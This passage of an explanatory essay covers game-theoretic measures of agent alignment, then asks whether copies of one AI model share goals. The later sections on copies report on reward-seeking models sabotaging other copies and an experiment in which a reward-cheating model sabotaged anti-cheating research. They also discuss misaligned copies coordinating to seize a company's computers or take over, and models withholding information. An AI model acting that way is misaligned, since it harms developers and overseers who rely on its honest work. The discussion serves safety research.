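Sourbut and colleagues tested these limits on random games with about ten outcomes. They held three of the measures at 0.9, varied the fourth, and generated 25 games at each step. The principals' welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to small games being easy to coordinate in. Low collective alignment also capped the principals' welfare when the other measures were nearly perfect. In games with up to 1,000 outcomes, the overall pattern was the same, but the limits were further from the actual losses.

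In these simulations, a program selected the outcomes that fitted each level of capability. No agents learned or reasoned, so the results check the mathematics but don't show how real AI systems behave.

Real systems also have no payoff table, so the measures have to be estimated. In another test, the researchers estimated them from samples of outcomes and their payoffs in 100 random games of various sizes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because judging capability requires comparing what the agents achieved with outcomes that may never occur. The method also requires observing the agents both alone and together.

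### Splitting a game in two

An older approach doesn't reduce a game to one score. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, split every two-player game into a common part, in which the players have identical payoffs, and a competitive part, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The common part is the average of the two payoffs in each cell. The competitive part is how far each player is above or below that average. For the cars:

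| | Both take A | Only car 1 takes A | Only car 2 takes A | Both take B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Common part, for each car** | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Competitive part, for car 1** | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| **Competitive part, for car 2** | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The cars compete only over which of them gets Route A to itself. They agree that taking different routes is better than both taking Route B.

When two players have equal magnitudes, we can also use the split to calculate their collective alignment. The size of car 1's competitive part is √(2² + 2²), or 2.83. Dividing this by the car's magnitude of 4.33 gives 0.65, which is how far the cars fall short of perfect alignment.

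Kalai and Kalai use the split to recommend a fair result, the *cooperative-competitive value*, or coco value. The players take the best outcome in the common part, and then one pays the other based on the result they would get if they played the competitive part as a separate game. For the cars, the common part is worth up to 4 each. In the competitive part, both would choose Route A and get 0. They should therefore end up with 4 each, which they can achieve by taking different routes and having the car on Route A pay 2 to the other.

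The players' payoffs need not be equal. In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, a short note from the same year, two hot-dog vendors choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. If they choose the same place, they split the customers. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so they both go there and earn $300 and $100.

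The two vendors would earn the most in total, $680, if the first went to the beach and the second went to the airport. The common part is half of that total, $340 each. In the competitive part, both would choose the beach, which puts the first vendor $100 above their average and the second $100 below it. Adding the two parts gives a coco value of $440 for the first vendor and $240 for the second. To reach these amounts, the first vendor earns $600 at the beach and pays $160 to the second, who earns $80 at the airport.

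Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that this works only if the players can make binding agreements, pay each other and treat payoffs like money. Two cars that can't pay each other would have to take turns on Route A or accept unequal results.

### Which outcomes should count?

Except at the extremes, an alignment score depends on choices that the payoffs don't determine, such as how to measure size. In a worked example, Sourbut and colleagues use the largest single number instead of the Euclidean norm, and subtract the midpoint of the payoffs instead of the average. Collective alignment for the cars changes from 0.35 to ⅓, and the cars' alignment with their passengers changes from 0.24 and 0.90 to ⅓ and ⅚.

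The paper doesn't recommend this norm in general, because it can give the lowest score to agents that aren't exact opposites. Suppose one agent values three outcomes at −1, 0 and 1, and another values them at 1, 1 and −1. The second agent is indifferent between the first two outcomes, so its preferences aren't the exact opposite of the first agent's. But the largest difference between their payoffs is 2, the same as for exact opposites. The Euclidean norm avoids this problem.

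A more serious difficulty is deciding which outcomes to include. Suppose either car can also cause a crash in which both lose 100, whatever the other does. Neither car would do this, and both would still take Route A. But adding the crashes to the table raises collective alignment from 0.35 to 0.98, because avoiding a crash matters far more to both cars than getting Route A. The higher score is right in one sense, since the cars agree about what matters most, but it doesn't help us predict which routes they will take.

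*The Axiom of Consent* (2026) defines alignment as the correlation between two agents' objectives and makes the choice of outcomes an explicit part of the definition. The correlation between the cars' payoffs is 0.15 if we count the four original outcomes equally, 1 if we count only the outcomes where the cars take the same route, and −1 if we count only those where they take different routes.

Sourbut and colleagues argue that the result of a game doesn't change how far the players' preferences agree, so they give every outcome some weight when they measure agreement. They reject counting only the outcomes that rational agents might reach, because those outcomes depend on the agents' capabilities, which they want to measure separately.

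### Comparing one agent's utility with another's

Collective alignment also depends on comparing payoffs between agents. If we multiply car 1's payoffs by 10, neither car's preferences change, but the score rises from 0.35 to 0.78 because car 1's payoffs dominate the total and the group's welfare mostly reflects car 1's preferences. Two agents with exactly opposite preferences score 0 only if their payoffs are equal in magnitude, and they score 0.67 if one agent's payoffs are ten times as large as the other's.

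Sourbut and colleagues weight agents this way so that disagreement matters more when it involves someone with stronger preferences. This is reasonable when the utilities measure something comparable, such as the vendors' dollars. But an AI agent's utilities may only describe what it tends to choose. Sourbut and colleagues accept that such agents may have no welfare in the ordinary sense, and that their utilities may have no common scale.

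They reply that we can describe cooperation without one. Agents cooperate successfully when they make some of the group better off and no one worse off. Once no such improvement remains, the result is best under some weighting of the agents. We can therefore infer weights from the compromises the agents make, whether or not they are fair.

This reply is a better defense of the idea of successful cooperation than of the alignment score. If we have to see how agents compromise before we can weight their preferences, the score depends on what they do. Only a score of 1 avoids this problem, because it always means that the preferences are identical.

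### Capable agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Sourbut and colleagues also considered treating the ability to cooperate as part of the game. If agents could send signals, for example, the table would include the choices that signals make possible. In a footnote, they say that defecting would then be the "only thing to do" in a *true* Prisoner's Dilemma, so it would trivially count as the cooperative action. Agents with better cooperative abilities would not be in a true Prisoner's Dilemma.

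They left these abilities out of the table because otherwise an agent that learned to make binding promises would appear to have changed its preferences. But without these abilities, the two cars can't have an individual capability of 1 and a collective capability of 1 at the same time. An individual capability of 1 means that each car makes its best response to the other, so both take Route A and average 3. A collective capability of 1 means that they average 4, which requires one car to take Route B even though it would gain by switching.

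The two measures are consistent if individual capability describes how well agents do when each acts alone, and collective capability describes what they achieve when they can make agreements. The method for estimating the measures treats them this way. Binmore would say that making an agreement changes the game the agents are playing.

Other proposals make alignment depend on what the players do. In the online discussion *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*, Vanessa Kosoy suggested scoring a player by how well the other player does, compared with the best and worst results the first player could have given them. When both cars take Route A, each gets 3, but either could have given the other 6 by switching, so both score 0. If they take different routes, both score 1, because neither could have helped the other by switching.

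The cars' preferences are the same in both cases. Kosoy's measure is useful for judging how a player treated someone, but a designer can't use it to find out whether agents that failed had shared a goal. One commenter objected that the payoff table already determines how aligned the players are. Another participant replied that players don't always choose their best response, and that someone who goes out of their way to hurt you is less aligned with you than someone who doesn't.

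### Newer measures

More recent work often measures how much the agents' incentives would have to change for them to cooperate. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) let each agent keep a share of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. The *self-interest level* is the largest share that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate.

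In Adam and Eve's dollar game, this is just under ⅔, because Dove is better for anyone who values the other player's dollar at more than half of their own. Their collective alignment is 0.05, close to pure conflict, even though each would gain a dollar if they both switched from Hawk to Dove. A low alignment score therefore doesn't mean that cooperation would require a large change in motives.

For games too complex to solve on paper, Willis and colleagues estimate the level by training agents with different amounts of reward sharing. In one simulation of seven agents harvesting apples, the group's average reward was 295 when each agent kept 33% of its own reward and 540 when each kept 29%. More sharing did not raise it further. This estimate isn't fully separate from success, because it also depends on whether the agents learn to cooperate.

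*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) measures how close a game is to a *potential game*, in which each outcome can be given a single number that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff when that player switches alone. The car game is exactly a potential game if the number is 7 when both cars take Route A, 6 when they take different routes and 0 when both take Route B. For example, if one car leaves Route A while the other stays, its payoff falls from 3 to 2 and the number falls from 7 to 6.

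The cars therefore behave as if they were both trying to raise the same number, but that number is highest when both take Route A, which isn't the best outcome for them as a group. A game's closeness to a potential game helps predict whether players who keep improving their own choices will settle into stable choices, but it doesn't show that they want the same result.

Some evidence suggests that a score based on preferences can predict success. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) matched a player called Alice against committees of up to six other players and compared each committee's misalignment score with her lowest payoff in any equilibrium. Lower misalignment strongly predicted a higher payoff, and Alice usually did better than the theoretical worst case.

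All these calculations require payoffs, which no one can read directly off a language model. Yadav and colleagues, including Sourbut, instead used an experiment to separate willingness from ability. In ordinary runs of their information-sharing task, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 31% as many tasks as the simple program, and GPT-5-mini completed 39% as many. When the models only had to answer requests, Flash rose to 86% and GPT-5-mini fell to 19%. When they only had to request information and finish their own tasks, Flash fell to 26% and GPT-5-mini rose to 95%.

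Flash usually helped other agents but was bad at requesting information and finishing its own tasks, while GPT-5-mini could do its own work but often didn't help. Across eight models, general ability correlated only weakly with total output (0.16). Explicit instructions about what to request, send and submit roughly doubled the output of models that lacked competence. The small bonus for sharing helped models that withheld information.

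## Do copies of one AI system share a goal?

Nobody can read a payoff table off a language model, but it may seem unnecessary for deciding whether copies of one model share a goal. The copies have identical weights, so any goal one has, the others should have too. Forecasts often rely on this idea. *AI 2027*, for example, treats 300,000 copies of Agent-4 as one character. In a comment on Neyer's *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (2022), the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that if he were a very capable AI, he might not fully trust copies of himself, but would trust them far more than the rest of the world.

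Skalse's argument about copies that each want resources for themselves shows how copies can fail to share a goal. Suppose a company runs many copies of a *misaligned* model, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. One copy can help the others take control of the company's computers, but only by failing at its own task. If every copy wants to maximize the total number of paperclips, this copy will help whenever doing so leads to more paperclips. If each copy wants a high score on its own task, it will refuse unless the others can make helping worthwhile. We can't predict that the copies will act together just because their code is identical. Their goals must also be agent-neutral, like the paperclip goal, or each copy must count the others as itself.

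The same distinction limits the hope of playing dangerous AIs off against each other. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* discusses this idea, which rests on the claim that AIs misaligned with humanity are probably misaligned with one another too. That claim is plausible for systems that acquired their goals separately, but if training gave a model some strange agent-neutral goal, all its copies would share it.

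### What makes two AIs the same?

A language model is a large set of numbers, called *weights*, which engineers adjust during training. Each running copy reads some text, called its *context*, and computes intermediate results, called *activations*, on the way to its output. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* asks when two actions come from the same AI, and finds that the answer depends on which of these things we compare. Here are the main senses, with what each would tell us about goals:

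| What the actions have in common | Example | What it tells us about goals |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Two copies of a model work for different customers | The goals have the same form, but "my task" may refer to different tasks |
| Context | One copy gives two replies in a conversation | "My task" usually refers to the same task |
| Activations | Two replies build on the same calculations about a shared opening text | The replies can follow one plan, but may serve different goals |
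| Memory | Several copies read and write the same notes | The copies can pass on facts, plans and perhaps goals |
| Reward | Two copies each solve half a problem and get one score for the whole | Training favours whatever helps both halves |
| Role in training | Many copies write code, each with its own score | The copies learn similar habits but apply them to separate tasks |

Copies of one AI system can have the same weights but different rewards. For example, a single model could play the red, blue and green players in a game, with a separate score for each colour. The weights and context would be the same throughout, but training would not directly reward red's moves for helping green. Engineers could also train two models with different weights, such as Claude and GPT, on a single score by having them take turns as one player.

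Of these senses, shared reward bears most directly on shared goals, because training then strengthens actions that lead to the same result, but it doesn't prove that the copies share a goal. Identical weights guarantee only that the copies share the function *g*(world, agent), which may rank worlds differently depending on which copy is the agent.

A commenter on the list proposed adding *revealed identity*, which depends on whether an AI thinks of another AI as itself and cooperates with it accordingly. This could vary even between copies with the same weights. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) surveys research on whether an AI's identity belongs to the model, to the character it plays or to a single running copy. It covers a study by Douglas and colleagues, who found that an AI can behave differently depending on how its identity is described to it.

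Designers can also choose how much their systems share. In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks whether a network of self-driving cars is one agent or many. The cars could all pursue one objective but keep their data separate for privacy, which would make them a team in Marschak's sense. Or they could pool their data while each served its own passenger. The same question applies to a single car over time. When its owner sells it, the car could erase what it knows and keep its objective, or keep what it knows and start serving the new owner. Agents can share preferences without sharing beliefs, or beliefs without preferences, so asking whether the cars are "one agent" combines the question of whether they want the same things with the question of whether they believe the same things.

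### Reward for one copy or for all of them

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward for its performance, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Some researchers worry that a model trained this way will come to care about the reward itself, and in 2026 they debated whose reward it would care about.

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a model that wants only high reward on its current *episode*, meaning all the actions that share a reward with the current one. An episode need not match a single conversation. Several copies that work on parts of a project and receive one reward for the result are in the same episode. But if a model does some work and then receives a separate reward for finding mistakes in it, the work and the check are different episodes.

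Suppose copy 1 expects a reward of 6 on its task, and copy 2 expects 2 on a separate one. Copy 1 has time to raise either its own reward to 7 or copy 2's to 8. An *on-episode* reward seeker raises its own reward. A *beyond-episode* reward seeker, which cares about the rewards of all copies that share its weights, helps copy 2, because that makes the total 14 instead of 9.

The on-episode seeker's copies all have the goal "that I get high reward on this episode", but each means a different episode. Like Lewis's two amnesiacs in different libraries, each can get what it wants whatever the others do, so they aren't necessarily rivals. But some training methods score an attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same problem. Redwood Research points out that these methods could reward a copy for sabotaging the others, if it found a way. A model trained like this might want a higher reward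 than its copies get, and its preferences would then be opposed to theirs.

Redwood Research also imagines a more narrowly selfish model that, at each step, cares only about the later rewards that will reinforce that one action. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of a task, which counts towards every action, so this model would behave like an on-episode seeker. If engineers scored its actions separately, what it did early in a task could work against what it did later. Even a single copy would then aim for different rewards from one step to the next.

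Copies of a beyond-episode seeker want the same outcome, but only because each copy counts reward to any of them as "my reward". A rival company's model might have a goal of the same form but want high reward for its own copies. A long time horizon doesn't make a goal agent-neutral either. If each copy wants to be powerful itself in fifty years, the copies have different aims, whereas they would share an aim if they all wanted there to be more paperclips then.

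### Which self does training favour?

One argument for expecting indexical goals is based on *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Anthropic suggests that a model does this partly by learning *personas*, patterns that represent the characters in the text. Human characters often want things for themselves, so a model that plays such a character may too.

Another argument is that training discourages copies from pursuing one another's rewards. Suppose several copies write parts of one program and each gets a score for its own part. A copy that stops to help another will score lower, so training will weaken whatever made it help. Even if the copies never interact, thinking about the others' rewards takes effort that doesn't raise a copy's score on its current task.

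This pressure may be weak when tasks are separate, because a model that cares about all its copies will behave almost the same as one that cares only about its current episode. A capable model could also notice the pressure and act selfishly during training to protect its wider aims. Caring about all copies and caring only about the current episode differ only in what the model counts as itself, so a small change in training might turn one motive into the other.

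Alex Meinke, an AI safety researcher, replied to both arguments. Meinke argued that pretraining might equally well favour goals about something in the real world over goals about a single run of the model, and cited as evidence an experiment with a model that had learned to cheat for reward. The model sabotaged research on preventing such cheating, apparently so that future copies could get reward more easily, although the sabotage did not increase its own reward on the task at hand. This evidence is only mild, as Meinke says, because the researchers had set out to produce a model that cheated, and a general hostility to their work could also explain the sabotage.

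Against the second argument, Meinke points to training in which a model does better if it identifies with its other instances. For example, agents now often hand parts of a job to copies of themselves, or continue working after a summary has replaced most of their context. Meinke expects that models currently get far more of this training than of the kind that sets copies against each other.

Jan Kulveit makes a similar argument in *The Pando Problem*. A model that learns to divide large tasks among its instances has an incentive to develop something like the attitude "I am part of a larger agent, performing a subtask". Kulveit compares this to split-brain patients, whose hemispheres still act together after surgeons disconnect them because they spent years learning to predict each other. Similarly, instances trained as parts of a whole might keep acting that way even if someone later set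 them against each other.

However, training copies on a divided task can't show which kind of goal a model has. If all the copies work for one reward, they are in the same episode by Redwood Research's definition, so an on-episode seeker has a reason to help them. Meinke's conclusion holds only if the habit of helping carries over to copies with separate rewards. That could happen, but the copies' success at joint tasks isn't evidence that it has.

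Goals may also change after training. Redwood Research doubts that narrow reward-seeking would survive much reflection, because the concept of reward fits many new situations badly and a model that cares only about its current reward has little reason to preserve that goal. Any small long-term goals the model also has are more likely to persist. In another essay, Redwood Research predicts that many misaligned AIs will either have self-regarding preferences or be unsure what they would value on reflection. Those that are unsure would then also be unsure whether other AIs would end up with the same goals. A reader objected that being unsure of your own values is no reason to doubt that someone else shares them, and that two copies that reflect in the same way might expect to reach the same unknown conclusion.

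Shared notes could make copies' goals more alike or less alike. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* considers whether goals could spread between instances through text memories. If one copy wrote down a persuasive reason to pursue some long-term aim, others might read it and adopt the aim. One critic expects this process to select goals less intensely than reinforcement learning does, so if training hasn't produced a desire for power, shared notes probably won't either.

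Selfish copies could still act together. A takeover could benefit them all if the winners gave every copy the highest possible reward. Redwood Research identifies two obstacles to this in its discussion of the model that is selfish at every step. Whoever gained control of the rewards would have no selfish reason to reward those who had helped. And if every copy expected a reward regardless of what it did, each would prefer to let the others take the risks. But after a takeover, the winners would give up almost nothing by rewarding the helpers, so even a slight concern for them might be enough. Redwood Research therefore takes little comfort from these obstacles.

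### Cooperation without a shared goal

Agents with different goals may also cooperate because they reason alike. Conitzer asks what you should do in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin who always makes the same choice as you. Under *causal decision theory*, you consider only what your choice causes. Your choice doesn't cause your twin's, so you should defect. Under *evidential decision theory*, you choose the option that would give you the best expectations if you learned that you had chosen it. If you cooperate, you can expect your twin to cooperate too, so you should cooperate, even if you care only about yourself.

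In another of Conitzer's examples, the twins are one person on different days. You are in a two-day lockdown and can't remember whether this is the first day or the second. Each morning you can eat a cookie, which is worth +1 to you that day and −3 the next day, and you care only about today. A causal reasoner eats the cookie, since nothing can change what happened yesterday. An evidential reasoner thinks that eating today means probably eating on both days. There is an even chance that today is the second day, in which case yesterday's cookie has already made today worse by 3. Eating is then worth 1 − ½ × 3 = −½ on average, and not eating is worth 0, so the evidential reasoner doesn't eat. The person's indexical goal concerns a different day each morning, but the evidential reasoner still does better on average over the two days.

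Two AI systems are rarely exact copies with identical instructions. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that are merely similar. Suppose all the players in a symmetric game follow the same strategy, and one of them considers switching. That player expects each of the others to make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise to keep the original strategy. The original strategy is a *similarity equilibrium* if no switch would improve the player's expected payoff. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0. When *b* is 1, the strategy must be whichever is best if everyone follows it, so exact copies always choose High in Hi-Lo.

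In Adam and Eve's dollar game, suppose both are selfish and expect to play Hawk. If Adam switches to Dove, he loses $1, but Eve switches too with probability *b*, which brings him $2. His expected gain of 2*b* dollars exceeds his loss when *b* is above ½, so both will then play Dove. The threshold was the same for *a*, the value each player put on a dollar received by the other. Someone who saw Adam play Dove couldn't tell whether he cared about Eve or just expected her to choose as he did.

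Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how much can go wrong when similarity isn't perfect. If *n* players are all similar to one another to degree *b*, then

shortfall ≤ *R* × (1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹)

where the shortfall is how far a player's payoff in a similarity equilibrium falls below the payoff from the best common strategy, and *R* is the difference between the player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. With two players and a similarity of 90%, the limit is 10% of the range, or 30 cents in the dollar game. With ten players it is 61%. This is only a guarantee against the worst case, and in many games similar players do better. For example, any similarity above ½ is enough for full cooperation in the public goods game that Kundu and colleagues studied.

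Similarity can be a handicap when the best plan requires agents to do different things. For example, the two cars from the previous section average 4 if they choose different routes and 3 if both take Route A. Exact copies with no way to tell themselves apart can't agree on which of them takes which route. They do best if each chooses Route A with 80% probability, which gives an average of 3.2.

A causal decision theorist would reject this approach for a one-off game between separate agents. Kundu and colleagues offer it as a description of how language models behave and don't try to determine whether it is rational. But similarity can also support cooperation in a way that causal reasoners accept. Conitzer describes *program equilibrium*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. If both submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise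 defect", neither player gains by submitting something else. However, even a trivial difference in the code makes both programs defect.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) replaces the code with a single number that measures how different the two programs are. Suppose Adam and Eve each have a program that can keep $1 or give the other player $3. Each player chooses a threshold, and their program gives only if the reported difference is no higher than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between their thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always give, and each player gets $3.

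If Adam lowers his threshold to 0.9, his program keeps the dollar 20% of the time, which earns him 20 cents on average. But the gap between the thresholds is now 0.1, so Eve's program gives only 90% of the time, which costs him 30 cents on average. So he is better off leaving the threshold at 1. Here Adam's choice of program causes Eve's program to act differently, so he can cooperate without caring about Eve or accepting evidential decision theory.

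With a suitable measure of difference, this arrangement can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the other could limit them to. But agents don't reliably find such outcomes. In experiments, programs that started at random and learned to respond to each other generally ended up defecting. Programs that were first trained to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation after further training.

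### What language models do when they face themselves

Kundu and colleagues tested nine language models in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all but the oldest model, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but stopped cooperating as similarity rose further.

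The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly for their own benefit. They regularly mentioned maximising their own payoff and hardly ever mentioned the welfare of both players. As similarity rose, they more often reasoned that the other player would choose as they did, in up to 96% of cases. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why a model acts, but this reasoning fits an explanation based on *b* better than one based on *a*, so the models could cooperate with their copies without sharing a goal with them.

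Kundu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln, in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected its partner to reason the same way, not on whether the partner was the same model. More capable models may be more willing to cooperate when they expect their partner to reason as they do. In tests that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.7, more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

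But the models didn't always reason well about similarity. When the researchers said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only two of the five models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, recognised it as noise. Even those two sometimes cooperated when the meaningless score was 100%. Some of the cooperation may be a response to the word "similar" rather than a prediction about the other player.

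Similarity scores based on real behaviour gave mixed results. When the researchers compared the models' answers to moral or personality questions, the models recovered about 72% of the possible benefit of cooperating. When the researchers compared answers to very hard academic questions, the scores were so low that the models almost always defected.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether a model acts differently when told that its partner is itself. In each of 20 rounds of a public goods game, two models received 10 points each and chose how many to put into a pool, which grew by 60% and was then split equally. Every point a model contributed lowered its own score by 0.2 points and raised its partner's by 0.8. The researchers told the models to prioritise either the common good or their own payoff, or gave them only the rules. They also told each model that it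 was playing either "another AI agent" or itself. The second statement was false, because they had paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3.

When both players had selfish instructions, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 each contributed about 3 points more per round when told they were playing themselves. When both had instructions to serve the common good, being told this lowered GPT-4o's contribution by about 2.3 points. Long and Teplica then reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models who they were playing and no longer asked them to explain their reasoning. The increase for selfish players shrank to about 0.1 points for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Sonnet 4.

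In a third study, four real copies of a model played together. Sonnet 4, instructed to serve the common good, now contributed up to 2.5 points more when told that the others were copies. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Since the players were copies in both conditions, any change came from what the models believed about their partners.

These changes are hard to interpret as evidence about goals. Every point in the pool raises the total by 0.6, so a model that wanted the largest total would normally contribute all 10 points, whoever its partner was. A model that contributes less when told it is playing itself may expect itself to defect, or the wording may have made it suspicious. Long and Teplica suspect that beliefs about the partner's abilities are involved, but the models rarely commented on playing themselves. Experiments on shared tasks give no more reason to expect cooperation,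 since copies of o3 withheld information from one another even when they lost nothing by sharing it.

A one-sided choice would show whether a model values its copies' gains or cooperates with them only because it expects them to choose as it does. Suppose a model can keep 1 point or give 2 points to a partner that has no decision to make, and it knows which role it has. If it cooperates only because it expects copies to choose as it does, it should keep the point, because the copy has no choice to match with its own. If it gives the points to a copy but not to a different model, it values the copy's gain. The difference would matter in any forecast where one copy gains control and the others can no longer affect what it gets. If that copy had cooperated only because its partners reasoned as it did, it would then have no reason to keep sharing.

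## Should the definition of "goal" guarantee cooperation?

A model might give points to its copies only because it expects them to do the same for it. Only some of the definitions of "goal" that researchers use imply that the model and its copies then have a common goal. Anyone who expects agents with the same goal to cooperate might prefer a definition that guarantees they will.

### Four definitions

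Many theorists equate a goal with a ranking. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) separates the form of a goal from its meaning, as linguists do with sentences. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" differ in form but recommend roughly the same behaviour, so they mean roughly the same thing. For the standard theory of reinforcement learning, Abel and Ho define the meaning of a goal as a ranking, by preference, of *policies*, which are complete plans of action.

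This works well for a single agent, but with two agents it matters what they are ranking. In Adam and Eve's dollar game, selfish players both rank the policy of playing Hawk above playing Dove. Their rankings match only because each is ranking their own policies. If they instead rank whole worlds, including who gets the money, matching rankings mean identical preferences.

A goal can also be defined as a description that may refer to the agent holding it. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines a goal as a property that an agent's behaviour has to reach once or keep throughout. A self-driving car, for example, has to reach its destination once but drive safely throughout the trip. The property belongs to the agent's own behaviour, so two cars that each aim to be first through a junction have the same goal by this definition, though only one can achieve it.

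According to a third definition, an agent's goal is whatever function best predicts its behaviour. A fourth applies to actions rather than agents, and counts an outcome as a *collective goal* if several people's actions are jointly directed to it. Here is what follows if agents share a goal in each sense:

| What a goal is | Does sharing one rule out conflict? | Does it guarantee coordination? | Does it guarantee cooperation? |
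|---|---|---|---|
| A ranking of worlds | Yes | No | No |
| A description that may refer to its holder | No | No | No |
| The function that best predicts behaviour | No | No | No |
| A collective goal | No | Yes, but the outcome may not follow | Only by some definitions of cooperation |

The "yes" for rankings assumes that the agents also rank gambles alike and have no other goals. That answer doesn't hold for every definition that mentions the world. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness*, a reference page on a forum where people discuss AI safety, defines a goal as "a world-state that an agent tries to achieve". Two agents can aim for the same state but disagree about what to do if they can't reach it. The students in the minimum-effort experiments agreed about the best outcome, but when they fell short of it, each preferred to be the one who had put in less effort.

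### Two hunters and a bear

The idea of a collective goal comes from Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*. In their example, if tiny leaves fell from a tree, each leaf fell, but if tiny leaves blocked a drain, no single leaf need have blocked it. Similarly, if someone tries to block a drain by dropping in one cigarette butt a day, the actions together have the goal of blocking the drain, and this isn't just a matter of each action having that goal.

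Butterfill and Sinigaglia require that, when several people act, something coordinates all of those people's actions in a way that would normally help bring about the outcome. It could be an intention or an agreement, but it doesn't have to be in anyone's mind. Honey bees, for example, coordinate their foraging partly through scent marks.

Suppose two hunters from villages on opposite sides of a mountain track the same bear, unaware of each other. They shoot at the same moment, and the two wounds together kill it. Two friends then hide in a tree and kill another bear in the same way. All four hunters want a dead bear, but only the friends' actions have a collective goal. If the villagers care only about the bear's death, they have identical preferences but no collective goal, like the planters on opposite sides of the hill.

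A collective goal doesn't rule out conflict. *Collective Goals*, a page from the online philosophy course Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, says that an outcome is a collective goal if the agents' actions are coordinated and coordination of that type normally makes the outcome more likely. Two chess players seem to meet both conditions, because they take turns and follow the rules, which makes them more likely to finish the game. Finishing the game is then their collective goal, although each is trying to beat the other.

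A collective goal doesn't guarantee success either, since the friends might both miss. Butterfill and Sinigaglia leave open whether acting jointly also requires cooperation or commitment, as some other philosophers think. They found that audiences disagreed about almost every example they tried, including the villagers, who some people think are acting jointly.

Collective goals reliably come with coordination because coordination is part of their definition. The concept is useful for describing what a group is doing, but we can't use it to predict whether agents will coordinate, because we'd have to know that already to say they have a collective goal.

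### The case for a guarantee

One online exchange about AI alignment shows how a looser definition of "goal" can mislead people. A writer suggested that if people and AI systems agreed on the facts and on how to reason, including about ethics, they should arrive at the same plans, and there would be no need to address their goals separately. A reader asked what would happen if we cloned an agent and put both copies in a place with only enough resources for one. The clones would have to compete, although they were identical and in some sense had the same goals. The writer accepted the objection.

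The reader answered that agents can have the same goals without being aligned. If we define goals as rankings of worlds, the clones have different goals, and rivals for one prize never have the same goal.

This definition would keep forecasters from assuming that copies of an AI system share a goal just because they have the same weights and instructions. But it also means that two identical programs can have different goals, so we need another term, such as "the same indexical goal", for what they have in common.

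Ruling out conflict is a much weaker guarantee than ensuring cooperation, but it is still useful. If agents have identical preferences, the best outcome is always an equilibrium, and they have no reason to lie to one another about their plans.

### The case against a stronger one

If we went further and said that agents share a goal only if they cooperate, the claim that agents with the same goal cooperate couldn't help anyone predict their behaviour. Whiff and Poof would share a goal on days when they both pushed their buttons and not on days when neither did, even if they cared about the same thing throughout. Pettit's reply to Sen has a similar weakness, because no behaviour could count against it. Deutsch avoided the problem by defining only how people's goals were linked and then testing how they behaved.

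The stronger guarantee would also make us count failures of skill or information as differences in goals. Hammond and colleagues' two simulated drivers had learned different rules for making way for an ambulance, so we would have to say they had different goals. An engineer who believed this might try to change their goals, when telling them which side to use would have been enough.

Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science quotes a 2016 paper by Paulus, in which adults planned a joint action from the first trials but seven-year-olds improved with practice. It also quotes Gerson, Bekkering and Hunnius, who observe that planning for two people is harder than planning for oneself, even when the two share a goal. It is more natural to say that the children got better at planning than that they gradually came to share a goal, which is what we would have to say if sharing a goal guaranteed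 coordination.

The guarantee fails even if we apply it only to agents who are skilled and well informed. Whiff and Poof can know the whole table, and each can respond perfectly to what the other does, but they may still end up with 6 instead of 10. To save the guarantee, we would have to count choosing the better equilibrium as a skill. Agents with the same goal would then be certain to succeed only because we had defined "skilled" to exclude those who fail.

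### When behaviour points to the wrong goal

Goals can also be defined by what agents do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for this, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. Under this formula, a decision is directed at a utility function to the extent that we can predict the decision by assuming that the agent is maximising that function.

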